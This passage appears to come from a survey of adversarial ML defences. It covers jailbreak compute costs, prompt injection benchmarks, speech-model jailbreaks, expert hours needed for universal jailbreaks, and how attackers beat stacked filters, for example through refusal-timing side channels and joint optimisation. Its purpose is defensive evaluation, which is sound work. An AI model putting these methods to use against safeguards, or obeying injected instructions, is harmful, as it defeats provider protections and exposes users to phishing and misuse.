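Adversarial training produced the most robust of the 16 models in 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset and width, but the ranking of defences can differ within a single network type. The last row uses a frozen copy of CLIP's image encoder, so adversarial training probably altered only the small classifier on top of it, which would explain why it helped so little. A defender who can't retrain the main network may therefore gain more from cleaning. The figure of 3.9 is uncertain because the paper does not specify whether the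 attack's gradients passed through the cleaning step. If they didn't, an adaptive attack might need a much smaller change to the input.

Resolution also mattered, but whether larger pictures are easier to attack depends on how the change is measured. Between widths of 64 and 400 pixels, the typical per-value change needed to fool the best model fell by a factor of 2.4 on food pictures and nearly 5 on generated ones. This fits the earlier linear classifier, where an attacker with more inputs can change each one less. But the larger picture has 39 times as many values, so the total Euclidean length of the change rose on food pictures, from about 2.0 to 5.2.

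When attackers had the model's weights, forcing a chosen label required changing the input only 1.5 to 2 times as much, on average, as causing any error. In attacks on hosted models, aiming for a chosen label can raise the number of queries from dozens to thousands. Needing a particular label therefore hinders attackers much more when they don't have the weights.

### Defences that act too late

Cleaning can also fail because it happens at the wrong point. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do Input-Level Defenses Transfer to Observation-Level Attacks on VideoLLMs?*, tested input-level defences on language models that accept video. These models use only a sample of the frames, here 32, and compress the information extracted from those frames before the language part processes it.

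The five attacks are designed to get a harmful clip past a content moderation model without relying on small perturbations. Three are omission attacks, which aim to keep the clip out of the sampled frames. The other two are suppression attacks, which put the clip in every frame, as an inset picture or a transparent overlay that a person would easily notice, and rely on the information being lost as the model processes the video.

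Zhu and colleagues tested all 825 combinations of five models, 11 defences, five attacks and three kinds of harmful content. The defences included diffusion purification, image quilting and random padding. Each combination used 100 videos that had already fooled the undefended model.

An omission attack shows why no defence of this kind can be complete. Let V be a video, q the user's question and S the set of frames that the sampler picks. With a defence d, the model returns

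f(d(V_S), q)

where V_S stands for the sampled frames. Suppose the attacker's video V′ differs from a harmless one only in frames that the sampler skips. Then V′_S and V_S are identical, so d(V′_S) and d(V_S) are identical too, whatever d does. Even a perfect cleaning step leaves the model with the same answer for both videos.

For example, 32 frames spread evenly over ten minutes are about 19 seconds apart, so a ten-second clip can fit between two of them. The defender has to change the sampler to catch it. Shifting all the sampling times by a random amount would pick up a frame from the clip about half the time, though the model might still overlook a single frame.

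The omission attacks often left a few harmful frames in the sample, and the defences recovered an average of 4.9% of those videos. Against suppression attacks they recovered only 3.0%, although the harmful content was in every frame. Some of the defences seem to erase that content. By one measure, quilting made it 25% less recognisable to a separate image model, and diffusion purification made it 18% less recognisable. Changing the model helped more. When Zhu and colleagues removed its compression stage, the detection rate for two of the defences against suppression attacks rose from 4.8% to 11.0%.

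Even these low rates may overstate how well the defences work. All the videos had fooled the undefended model, some perhaps only narrowly, so almost any disturbance could make the model classify a few correctly.

The choice of model explained 25.4% of the variation in detection rates, the kind of content 9.4%, the attack 7.9% and the defence only 3.1%. The remaining 54.2% includes all the interactions between these factors, such as a defence that helps one model but not another, so the choice of defence can still matter in a particular system. The models also differed in size and training, so the 25.4% doesn't measure the effect of architecture alone.

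### Choosing a defence for each input

If no defence is always best, a defender could try to pick the best one for each input. *SAGE* does this for network intrusion detection, choosing from ten defences in four categories. The researchers prepared nine attacks at four strengths. They recorded which defence did best on each sample at one strength, and used those results to train a selector to predict the best defence for new samples. They tested the selector at the other three strengths.

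The table gives average F1 scores under attack. F1 combines missed intrusions and false alarms into one score, with 100 as the best possible.

| Dataset | Best single defence | Its score | SAGE | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | PGD adversarial training | 76.2 | 85.0 | 93.4 |
| WUSTL-IIoT | TRADES | 59.5 | 61.4 | 83.3 |
| X-IIoTID | Training with added noise | 80.3 | 84.9 | 95.9 |
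| Edge-IIoTset | Training with added noise | 79.7 | 82.6 | 86.5 |

The selector scored between two and nine points higher than the best single defence. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 201%, comes from the WUSTL-IIoT dataset alone. It is the mean of the percentage gains against nine attacks, and 200 percentage points of it come from one attack, DeepFool, against which the score rose from 2.13 to 40.47, a gain of 1,800%. The selector did worse than TRADES against five of the nine attacks on that dataset.

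Data augmentation beat adversarial training on two datasets, contrary to the results on images. This may be because the researchers generated every attack in advance, so no attacker adapted to the defence in use. They also didn't test any attacks designed to steer the selector towards a weak defence.

The selector also depends on having been trained on the attack it faces. When the researchers left DeepFool and two other attacks out of the training data, its score against DeepFool on WUSTL-IIoT fell from 36.24 to 0.99.

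The last column of the table suggests that the ten defences fail on different samples, since otherwise choosing the best defence for each sample in hindsight would do no better than the best single defence. Some of that advantage is luck, because with ten defences at least one will often be right by chance. Still, the differences matter, because stacking defences so that every input has to pass all of them helps only if they fail on different samples.

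### The arithmetic of stacked layers

The usual case for stacking rests on multiplication. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it, if each layer i misses an attack with probability mᵢ and the layers fail independently, the attack succeeds with probability

m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

Suppose three layers each let 20% of attempts through. If their failures are independent, 0.2³, or 0.8%, of attempts pass all three, and an attacker who keeps trying fresh inputs needs 125 attempts on average. An attacker who can solve the layers one at a time needs about five attempts for each, or 15 in total. Each further layer multiplies the attempts needed by five for the first attacker but adds only five for the second. With ten layers, the first attacker needs nearly ten million attempts and the second needs 50.

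*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) concludes from simplified models that a few more layers, or slightly better ones, may offset an exponential increase in the number of independent attackers. That is a strong argument for layering where the probabilities of getting past each layer multiply. They may not multiply if the layers share weaknesses, if feedback reveals which layer blocked an attempt, or if an attack optimises against all the layers together.

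**Shared weaknesses.** Suppose 10% of attempts exploit a flaw common to all three layers and always pass. If each layer independently lets through a ninth of the rest, its own failure rate is still 20%, so measuring each layer's rate separately would not reveal the shared flaw. But about 10.1% of attempts now pass all three layers, and the attacker needs about ten attempts on average, instead of the 125 needed if the layers failed independently. Adding more layers with the same flaw can never bring the rate below 10%.

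*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, allows for partly shared failures with the formula

P = P_independent^(1 − ρ) × P_worst^ρ

where P_worst is the failure rate of the worst single layer. Setting ρ to 0 makes the layers independent, and setting it to 1 makes them fail together. With three layers at 20% and ρ = 0.5, the result is 4%, or 25 attempts. For any ρ below 1, however, the formula still predicts that enough layers will bring the success rate close to zero, which is too optimistic if all of them have the same blind spot.

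When defences are tested together, their failures tend to coincide. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven jailbreak defences in which failures were positively correlated in all 15 pairs that the testers could measure, and more attacks got through than multiplying the individual failure rates would predict. Safety engineers have the same problem with physical barriers. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026) warns that the number of barriers does not show their combined effect, because a common cause can defeat several of them. It adds that using different kinds of barrier helps make them independent but does not guarantee it.

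An attacker without access to the system has to know which layer blocked an attempt in order to beat the layers one at a time. Response times can reveal this even if every layer returns the same error message. If one filter refuses in 10 milliseconds and another in 200, the delay identifies the filter. A defender can return the same refusal after the same delay in every case, but this makes refusals slower and less helpful to honest users. The attacker also needs a change that beats the second layer without undoing the success against the first. Where the changes needed for the two layers interfere with each other, the number of attempts will be between 15 and 125.

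A white-box attacker needs no feedback and can use joint optimisation to search for one input that passes every layer. If three layers take equal computation, each gradient takes about three times as much computation as for one layer, far less than 125 times. Success then depends on whether such an input exists within the perturbation budget.

Suppose an attacker can pass each of two layers by moving the input a distance of 1 in a particular direction. If the two directions are the same, one move of length 1 passes both layers. If they are at right angles, the shortest move that passes both has length √2, or about 1.41, and for three layers whose directions are all at right angles it is about 1.73. If the directions for two layers are 120 degrees apart, the shortest move has length 2, and if they are opposite, no move passes both. Layers with unrelated weaknesses therefore add little to the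 perturbation an attacker needs. The defender needs layers for which a change that helps the attacker pass one makes another harder to pass.

In 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* showed that small changes to an input could defeat early combined defences. One of these joined three independently designed defences, so designing them independently had not ensured that they had different weaknesses. Combining defences can still make an attack harder to devise. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen of the defences they broke in 2020, so an attacker facing several at once may have to work out several methods, though only once for each combination.

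### Defences that undo each other

A second defence can also weaken the first. Duddu and colleagues looked for a way to predict this without testing every pair. A simple existing rule treats two defences as compatible if they act at different stages (before, during or after training). The rule misses conflicts such as the one between watermarking and adversarial training. A model's owner can watermark it by planting a backdoor and later using it to prove where a copy came from, but adversarial training tends to remove backdoors, including the watermark.

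Their own rule uses up to three questions about a first defence and a later one:

1. Do both act at the same stage? If so, they conflict if the later one changes the whole model or all of the training data, because it may overwrite the first. Otherwise they are compatible.
2. If they act at different stages, does the first defence make use of a weakness, as a watermark uses a backdoor? If not, they are compatible.
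3. If it does, does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict.

Duddu and colleagues scored both rules by balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on compatible and conflicting pairs, so always answering "compatible" would score 50%. On eight pairs from earlier research, their rule scored 90% and the simple one 40%. On 30 new pairs, which they tested on pictures of clothing and faces, their rule scored 81% and the simple one 36%. Their rule's score rose to 86% after better settings resolved one apparent conflict. It then identified all 23 compatible pairs but still missed two of the seven conflicts.

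One of the two conflicts it missed is between adversarial training and pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to disable backdoors. When Duddu and colleagues pruned adversarially trained networks, robust accuracy fell from 76.6% to 46.0% on clothing and from 37.4% to zero on faces. No setting they tried prevented this. They suspect that the same weights store both the backdoor and what the network learned from adversarial examples. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose from 86.9% to 90.4% on clothing and from 73.4% to 80.3% on faces, so a defender who checked only that figure would have thought pruning had improved the network.

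Adding a method for explaining its answers and a watermark in the answers it returned did not reduce an adversarially trained network's robust accuracy. But all these pairs combine protections against different risks, so they don't show whether two defences against adversarial examples protect better together than either does alone. The clearest example of two such defences working better together in the benchmark tests is adversarial training on synthetic pictures.

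### Training and rejection in a radio classifier

*A Hybrid Training-time and Run-time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Modulation Classification* (Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues, 2024) combines a training procedure with a detector. In its scenario, a military transmitter slightly alters its signal so that an eavesdropper's network can't identify the modulation.

The training part is a form of adversarial training that gives each example its own perturbation budget εᵢ. The budget grows only until the attack on that example succeeds, so examples near a class boundary get small budgets and distort the boundary less. The method also softens each label y:

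ỹᵢ = (1 − cεᵢ)yᵢ + cεᵢu

Here c is a constant and u spreads weight over the classes, so an example with a larger budget gets a less certain label. With c = 1 and a budget of 0.2, the correct class keeps 80% of the label's weight plus its share of the remaining 20%.

After training, a second classifier reads the network's last internal features and rejects any signal whose highest score is below a threshold. The two parts should help each other, because training pushes the classes further apart in these features and leaves more space between them where the second classifier can reject signals. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold so that 10% of ordinary signals were also rejected.

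They attacked the whole system with PGD, following the gradient through both the detector and the network. With a perturbation at a hundredth of the signal's power, the results were as follows:

| System | Compared with | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New training, no rejection | Older training with noise and softened labels | 17% |
| New training and rejection | The older training with rejection | 12% |
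| New training and rejection | Adversarial retraining | 30% |

The first two rows are the closest to an ablation, a test that removes one component at a time. If the gains are percentage points, rejection added five points less with the new training than with the old, so the two layers stopped some of the same attacks. The comparison is imperfect because rejected attacks count as successes for the defender only when there is a detector. The study also doesn't separate the effects of the individual budgets and the softened labels.

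An older defence in the same tests combined adversarial retraining with an autoencoder, a network that flags signals it can't reconstruct well. Its designers had attacked only the classifier, but Zhang and colleagues optimised against both jointly. Their attack altered a signal until the classifier made a mistake, then until the autoencoder raised no alarm, and returned to the classifier whenever it classified the signal correctly again. The autoencoder's accuracy fell to 10%. It also rejected 10% of ordinary signals, so it apparently could no longer tell attacks from ordinary signals.

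The attack on the new system was probably weaker than it could have been. Its objective lowered the correct class's score relative to the highest-scoring wrong class but ignored the rejection threshold, which a wrong answer must also clear. The detector's gradient also shrinks exponentially with distance from its stored examples, and the tests included no gradient-free attack that could show whether this had weakened PGD.

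## Computing cost of attacks on language models

An attacker who alters a picture or a sound usually works within a perturbation budget, but text has no natural equivalent. A jailbreak prompt can be long and look very odd, provided the model gives the forbidden answer. Researchers therefore measure the effort of attacking a language model in queries, computation or expert time.

The five layers also apply to language models. Filters check the input for hostile text and block or remove it before it reaches the model. On the channel, a provider can limit queries, ban accounts and check each answer before the user sees it. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data. The training procedure can include safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Architecture-level defences change the model's internal activations while it runs.

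Most of these defences depend on a company hosting the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), which reviews two years of the institute's testing, notes that anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove refusal training and switch off separate filters. It reports early evidence that leaving out harmful training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills. This would also protect open-weight models, but how well it works in practice is unclear.

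### Counting an attack's operations

Ehghaghi and colleagues measure attacks in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a neural network. One run of a language model takes about

2 × N × L

operations, where N is the number of parameters and L the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it processes. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs about 4 trillion operations, or 4 TFLOPs, for an answer of 250 tokens. The total for an attack also includes any other models the attacker runs and a judge, a separate language model that decides whether each answer is harmful.

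One study compared three families of attack. Template attacks put the request into ready-made text. Rewriting attacks use a second language model to revise the prompt after each failure. Gradient attacks use the target's weights to search for text to add to the prompt, testing 128 candidates at each step. For an 8-billion-parameter model and a sequence of 100 tokens, each step takes about 210 trillion floating-point operations.

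A risk-compute curve plots the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation spent on each request. Suppose each query takes 4 TFLOPs, and an attacker tries 100 requests. If 40 succeed on the first query, the curve starts at 4 TFLOPs with a 40% success rate. If 20 more succeed on the second, the rate rises to 60% at an average of 6.4 TFLOPs, because only 60 requests needed a second query. The main summary figure is the average computation at which the success rate first reaches 50%, which is 6.4 TFLOPs in this example.

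### The effect of training and size

The next table gives this figure for Tulu3-8B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. The tests used 200 harmful requests and allowed ten queries for each. "Not reached" means the attack succeeded on fewer than half of the requests.

| Training stage | Template | Rewriting | Gradient | Template success after ten queries |
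|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.2 TFLOPs | 11.2 | 59.3 | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.4 | Not reached | Not reached | 50% |
| Preference training | 40.9 | 79.9 | 521.2 | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.7 | 72.4 | 503.6 | 90% |

Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, made template attacks require almost six times as much computation. The later training stages reversed much of that increase. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data contained few adversarial prompts, and that rewarding correct answers in the final stage may have weakened refusals. A developer who tests only the finished model wouldn't know that an earlier version was harder to attack.

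Larger models also took more computation to attack, mainly when the attack used gradients. Reaching 50% success took about 20 times as much computation on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version for gradient attacks, and 2.8 times as much for template attacks. After ten queries, the gradient attack's success rate was 99% on the smaller model and 73% on the larger one, while the template attack's was 99% and 94%.

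Most of the 20-fold rise probably comes from the model's size, since each step on the larger model takes up to 15 times as much computation. Honest users' queries also take more computation on the larger model, so the attacker's computation relative to theirs rises much less than 20-fold. The 2.8-fold rise is hard to interpret because the judge has 8 billion parameters whatever the target's size. Ten answers of 320 tokens from the smallest model would take only 3.2 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the 8.2 TFLOPs reported for that model. Including this fixed amount hides much of the growth in the computation needed to run the target.

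Safety training can increase the compute needed for one attack and reduce it for another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety, which raised the compute needed for template attacks from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs and for rewriting attacks from 31.3 to 44.8 TFLOPs. But the gradient attack reached 50% success against the SafeRL version at 189 TFLOPs, having never reached it against the original model, and its success rate after ten queries rose from 36% to 67%. The training used adversarial prompts in natural language, whereas gradient attacks tend to find strings of tokens that nobody would write.

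The computation needed for an attack also varied by a factor of about five between categories of harm. Template attacks on the SafeRL model needed the most computation for harassment and the least for cybercrime. The average is therefore a poor estimate of what an attacker would need to get help with one particular crime.

Transfer attacks prepared with gradients on the smallest Qwen2.5 model succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B. With more computation on the small model, the success rate rose quickly at first and then levelled off.

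### Limits of the operation counts

The absolute figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. An 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 2,000 tokens, the typical length stated in the paper, needs about 32 TFLOPs for a single check, yet several reported totals are below 10 TFLOPs. Comparisons between models are probably more reliable because the same accounting applies to each.

All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Ten queries is a small allowance for gradient attacks, which often run for hundreds of steps, so "Not reached" may mean only that the test stopped early. The automated judge produces both false positives and false negatives, and counts a vague harmful answer the same as a useful one. None of the attacks adapted to a particular defence, although Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which adaptive attacks defeated twelve published defences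 at high rates.

The attacks take little computation, even if the figures are too low by a factor of ten. A graphics card that sustains 100 trillion operations a second would perform 521 TFLOPs, the highest total in the table, in about five seconds. In practice, the gradient experiments took three to ten hours on one card for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. At $2 an hour for the card, each request costs 3 to 10 cents. By the work-factor standard, none of these models would deter an attacker with any real use for the answer.

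### Filters and training against prompt injection

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that a language model processes for somebody else. *PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compared defences against this attack under one protocol. The injected instructions were meant, for example, to make the model advertise a product or send the user to a phishing site.

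One rewriting attack needs no access to the weights. A small language model produces varied versions of the injected text, then revises them depending on whether the defence caught them or the target ignored them. The table gives results on one set of 200 question-answering tasks. The last column is the average number of iterations divided by the success rate.

| Defence | How it works | Accuracy without an attack | Attack success rate | Average iterations | Iterations per success |
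|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | Removes injected text | 99% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PromptGuard | Blocks suspicious text | 91% | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text | 98% | 98% | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| PISanitizer | Removes injected text | 99% | 93% | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| PIGuard | Blocks suspicious text | 98% | 84% | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| DataSentinel | Blocks suspicious text | 98% | 84% | 1.9 | 2.3 |
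| SecAlign++ | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 76% | 30% | 4.6 | 15.2 |

The first six defences act at the input, and the attack usually defeated them within one or two iterations. Against SecAlign++, which is applied during training, the attack averaged 4.6 iterations, but it failed on 70% of the tasks, and the failed attempts also used iterations. The attacker therefore needed about 15 iterations for every success, compared with one or two against the input defences. An iteration can involve several versions of the text, so the number of queries is higher. Even so, an attack took only about eight seconds on average.

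SecAlign++ also cut the model's average score on ordinary tasks across all 13 datasets from 74% to 58%. AttentionTracker, a detector that looks for unusual patterns in the model's internal attention, held the attack's average success rate to 1%. However, it blocked so many harmless documents that the score on ordinary tasks fell to 15%.

The ranking changed completely under a gradient attack. On a set of news articles to summarise, it succeeded 86% of the time against SecAlign++ but only 63% of the time against the undefended model. It succeeded 4% of the time against DataFilter and never against DataSentinel. Like the SafeRL model, SecAlign++ had been trained against natural-language attacks, which left it open to gradient attacks. The attack may have rarely succeeded against the filters only because it wasn't designed to get past them.

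A filter's apparent robustness also depends on which rewriting attack is used to test it. On another question-answering set, an older rewriting attack succeeded 5% of the time against PISanitizer and 15% against PIGuard, while the new one succeeded 85% of the time against PISanitizer and 71% against PIGuard. A defender who had tested with the older attack would have greatly overestimated how much computing an attacker needs.

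Some injections need no optimisation. If the user asks a factual question, the attacker can put a false statement in a document that the model will consult. There is no hidden instruction to detect or ignore. Such attacks succeeded 81% of the time without a defence and between 44% and 82% of the time with the defences in the table. To stop them, a defender would have to check the facts against other sources.

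### The defender's computation

Adversarial training might become impractical if larger models needed ever more computation to defend. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses existing data from Howe and colleagues to examine how the computation needed for defence grows. Canale preregistered the analysis, publishing the method and decision rules before looking at the results.

The data cover eight sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. Howe and colleagues had turned the models into classifiers, mainly for spam, and adversarially trained them against gradient attacks. Canale counted all the computation used in this training, including the search for adversarial examples, until the attack success rate fell to 10% and stayed there at the next check. A model's ordinary accuracy also had to stay within two points of its starting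 value.

The computation needed grew roughly as

N^0.60

where N is the number of parameters. Making a model ten times as large therefore multiplied the cost of defending it by about four. All the models had read the same amount of text in pretraining, so their pretraining cost grew in proportion to N. As a share of that cost, defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent was 0.42 to 0.78, and estimates for three other tasks were between 0.35 and 0.49.

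The exponent may be too low. The smallest model trained for up to 60 rounds and the largest for only five, and the attacks became stronger more gradually for the small models. These differences probably inflated the compute used for the small models. Canale also found weak signs that the compute needed rises faster at larger sizes. The result also depends on the attack used in training. When Howe and colleagues trained with a weaker attack that changed tokens at random, no model reached the 10% target against the gradient attack with any amount of compute they tried.

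The result concerns how much computation a defender needs against an attack of fixed strength. Attackers can also use more computation, and Canale cites Howe and colleagues' finding that attacks gained more from extra computation than adversarial training did. An attacker could therefore still win this way even if defence takes less computation. A spam classifier, which gives one of two answers, is also very different from a chatbot, which can respond to a harmful request in countless ways.

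### Defences for models that accept speech

Speech is a continuous signal that the attacker can adjust, so ordinary PGD works again. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) applied adversarial training to two models that answer spoken questions. They alternated passes on harmful questions altered by PGD with passes on harmless ones. The harmful set contained only four hours of speech.

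The models were tested with 50 PGD steps on 66 harmful questions. The table gives the share of safe answers and the average number of steps in a successful attack.

| Training | Safe answers, 3-billion-parameter model | Steps | Safe answers, 800-million-parameter model | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 12.1% | 8 | 4.5% | 5 |
| Ordinary safety training | 48.5% | 17 | 7.6% | 13 |
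| Adversarial training, best version | 71.2% | 19 | 33.3% | 19 |

For the larger model, ordinary safety training had already doubled the number of steps. Adversarial training added only two more steps and mainly made more attacks fail. The safety figures are probably too high, because the judge flagged only 65% of the answers that people considered unsafe. If it also missed 35% of unsafe answers here and flagged no safe ones, the best model gave safe answers to about 56% of the questions.

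Activation patching changes the signals inside a model without retraining it. In *SPIRIT*, Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025) identified the neurons whose activity changed most when an attacker altered a recording. The defence runs the model on a denoised version of each recording, then copies those neurons' activity into the model's run on the original.

Without a defence, the attack succeeded about 79% of the time against Qwen2-Audio. Patching stopped up to 99% of the successful attacks. Denoising the recording stopped 99.2%, but lowered the quality of ordinary answers from 6.77 to 6.28 on a ten-point scale. Patching 5% of the neurons in the language part of the model left quality at 6.80.

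These results overstate how well patching would work in practice. For the safety tests, Djanibekov and colleagues took the replacement activity from the clean recording, which a real defender wouldn't have. They used a denoised copy only when they measured the quality of ordinary answers. The attacks came from tests on the undefended model, so none was designed to survive patching. They scored answers by looking for signs of compliance in the text, so a meaningless answer could count as safe.

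The defence triples the computation for each query, and denoising adds more. As with slow image purifiers, this burdens honest users about as much as an attacker. Both speech studies gave the attacker direct access to the sound file, which is easier than playing an attack through a loudspeaker.

### Expert hours

The main resource needed to attack a hosted model with several safeguards is often an expert's time to devise the attack. AISI measures how long its testers need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many harmful requests. By December 2025, AISI had found one for every system it had tested.

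In tests of two systems released six months apart, the time needed for a successful attack using requests about biological misuse rose from 10 minutes to over 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long. The two times are not directly comparable, because the 7-hour attack required a new jailbreak, while the 10-minute one used a publicly known weakness, so somebody else had already done most of the work. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts to develop the 7-hour attack.

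The gains are also limited to certain kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker reports that jailbreaking one model took about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. According to AISI, the difference between systems depends mostly on how much effort companies put into their defences. In data from a public competition, models' general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in their resistance to attack.

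Filters trained on written rules have withstood far more testing. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype resisted thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, though it refused too many harmless requests and needed much more computation. A later version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), combines separate filters with probes that read the model's internal activations. It needs a fortieth of the computation of an earlier baseline filter and refuses 0.05% of ordinary traffic. In over 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an undefended model would give.

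These totals add up the time of many testers who failed, whereas AISI's 7 hours is how long a successful attack took. If successes came at a constant rate, none in 1,700 hours would suggest an average of at least 570 hours per success. But hours spent by different people aren't interchangeable, because a hundred people who each give up after 17 hours may all miss an attack that one specialist would find in 40.

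Strong protection in one area has not extended to all others. Penligent, a security company, summarises OpenAI's account of testing before the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, in which AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

At $100 an hour, a 7-hour jailbreak costs about $700, thousands of times as much as the computation for one of the gradient attacks on small models. The attacker can spread that cost over every later use, so it falls to 70 cents per request after 1,000 requests, unless the provider finds and blocks the jailbreak first. A provider that monitors its traffic and fixes weaknesses quickly therefore raises the cost per request, even if new jailbreaks take no longer to find.

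## Attacks seen on deployed systems

Attackers of deployed systems can change an input as much as they like. A fraudster can wear a mask, crop a logo or try many variations, and will usually choose whatever is easiest. Most defences tested on benchmarks guard against small, carefully computed changes, so their practical value depends on whether real attackers make such changes.

### Masks, wigs and borrowed faces

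Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks on ID.me, a company that checked people's identities for US state unemployment offices. In the second half of 2020, ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks. People trying to fraudulently claim pandemic unemployment benefits wore masks, used deepfakes (synthetic video or images of a face), or showed pictures or videos of somebody else.

This figure counts only the attempts that the company noticed, so it doesn't show what share of attempts succeeded. ID.me's broader claims about fraud warrant more caution. Techdirt (2022) reports that 654,292 people in California started the company's checks between 28 January and 8 March 2021, and that only half finished. ID.me's chief executive, Blake Hall, argued that those who didn't finish were scammers, but many may have been honest claimants who gave up.

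According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man used ID.me to verify fake driving licences as part of a $2.5 million fraud. Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* reports that the licences showed his face in a curly wig, though Vassilev and colleagues say he wore wigs to evade face recognition. If the software compared his selfie with a licence photo of the same man, the match was correct, and a perfectly robust model would have made it too. ID.me's mistakes were to accept forged documents and to miss the same face on several accounts.

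Techdirt suggests that human reviewers might have stopped this fraud immediately. ID.me had human reviewers, but they mainly saw people the software had rejected. Reuters' *Spending to fight U.S. unemployment fraud brings boost* (2021) explains that claimants who failed the automatic check could show more documents to a "trusted referee" on a video call. About 15% of unemployment claimants needed a call. At that rate, the 654,292 Californians would have needed about 98,000 calls in under six weeks. Even then, a fraudster the software accepted could have avoided the referees.

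These checks also reject some honest people. Vice's *Facial Recognition Failures Are Locking People Out of Unemployment Systems* describes a gig worker in Las Vegas who lost his benefits after ID.me failed to identify him. Hall said the face match was about 99.9% accurate. Even if that is right, it would fail one honest user in 1,000, which is hundreds of people when a state sends hundreds of thousands through the system.

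### Phishing pages

Phishing pages imitate a company's website to steal passwords, and some detectors look for them by comparing screenshots with the real sites. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) examined pages that had left one commercial detector uncertain. Vassilev and colleagues report that 100 of 4,600 such pages were adversarial examples. The attackers used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images, and apparently no optimisation.

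These numbers don't show how common adversarial pages are. Apruzzese and colleagues' slides give a total of 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data, and the researchers looked closely at only a small subset of the rest.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, by Ji, Lee and colleagues (2025), has a much larger sample. They ran phishing detectors on up to 451,514 real phishing pages from 2021 to 2023, then inspected 1,000 missed pages for each of six detectors. The table covers the four detectors that use logos.

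| Detector | Missed pages with an obvious visual change | Missed pages with a logo close to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Involution | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| Phishpedia | 73.6% | 26.4% |
| PhishIntention | 55.5% | 44.5% |
| PhishZoo | 35.1% | 64.9% |

The obvious changes included removing the logo, changing its colours, adding text and covering the page with a pop-up. Some may not have been meant to evade these detectors, since the criminals may just have copied the real sites badly.

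The close copies are the best hint of more sophisticated attacks. In one group of 206 that Phishpedia missed, 190 had similarity scores between 0.6 and the detection threshold of 0.83. Ji and colleagues suggest that attackers may be keeping their logos just below the threshold. But this pattern can also arise without any optimisation, because a missed logo has to score below the threshold and a close copy will naturally score near it.

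A phishing page has to deceive the visitor as well as the detector. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Most of the pages that the security company supplied were crude, but some well-made pages deceived most participants, including IT experts.

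### Attacking a whole system

A real attacker usually has to get past more than one model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers. The first layers block large-scale attacks, such as those that need many queries, and don't necessarily use machine learning. Deep learning is most useful in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its verdict, which makes the layers harder to beat one at a time because a spammer may not learn which action led to detection.

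Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a black-box detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an attack algorithm. A criminal in a hurry might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

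There is little survey evidence on which defences firms use. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Grosse and colleagues in which practitioners, asked whether they secured their machine learning systems, replied "Why do so?" That suggests security was a low priority at the time, but the survey predates ChatGPT and many of the systems now in use.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against gradient attacks bring network intrusion detectors too little benefit to justify the burden, because outsiders can't see these models' gradients and normally can't query them. But *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that attackers can also search for adversarial inputs without gradients.

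### Demonstrations on deployed products

Researchers have fooled several commercial products, but no criminal attacks are known to have resulted. Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrations against Cylance's malware detector and Proofpoint's email protection, among others. These show that a weakness exists, but not that anyone has exploited it for gain.

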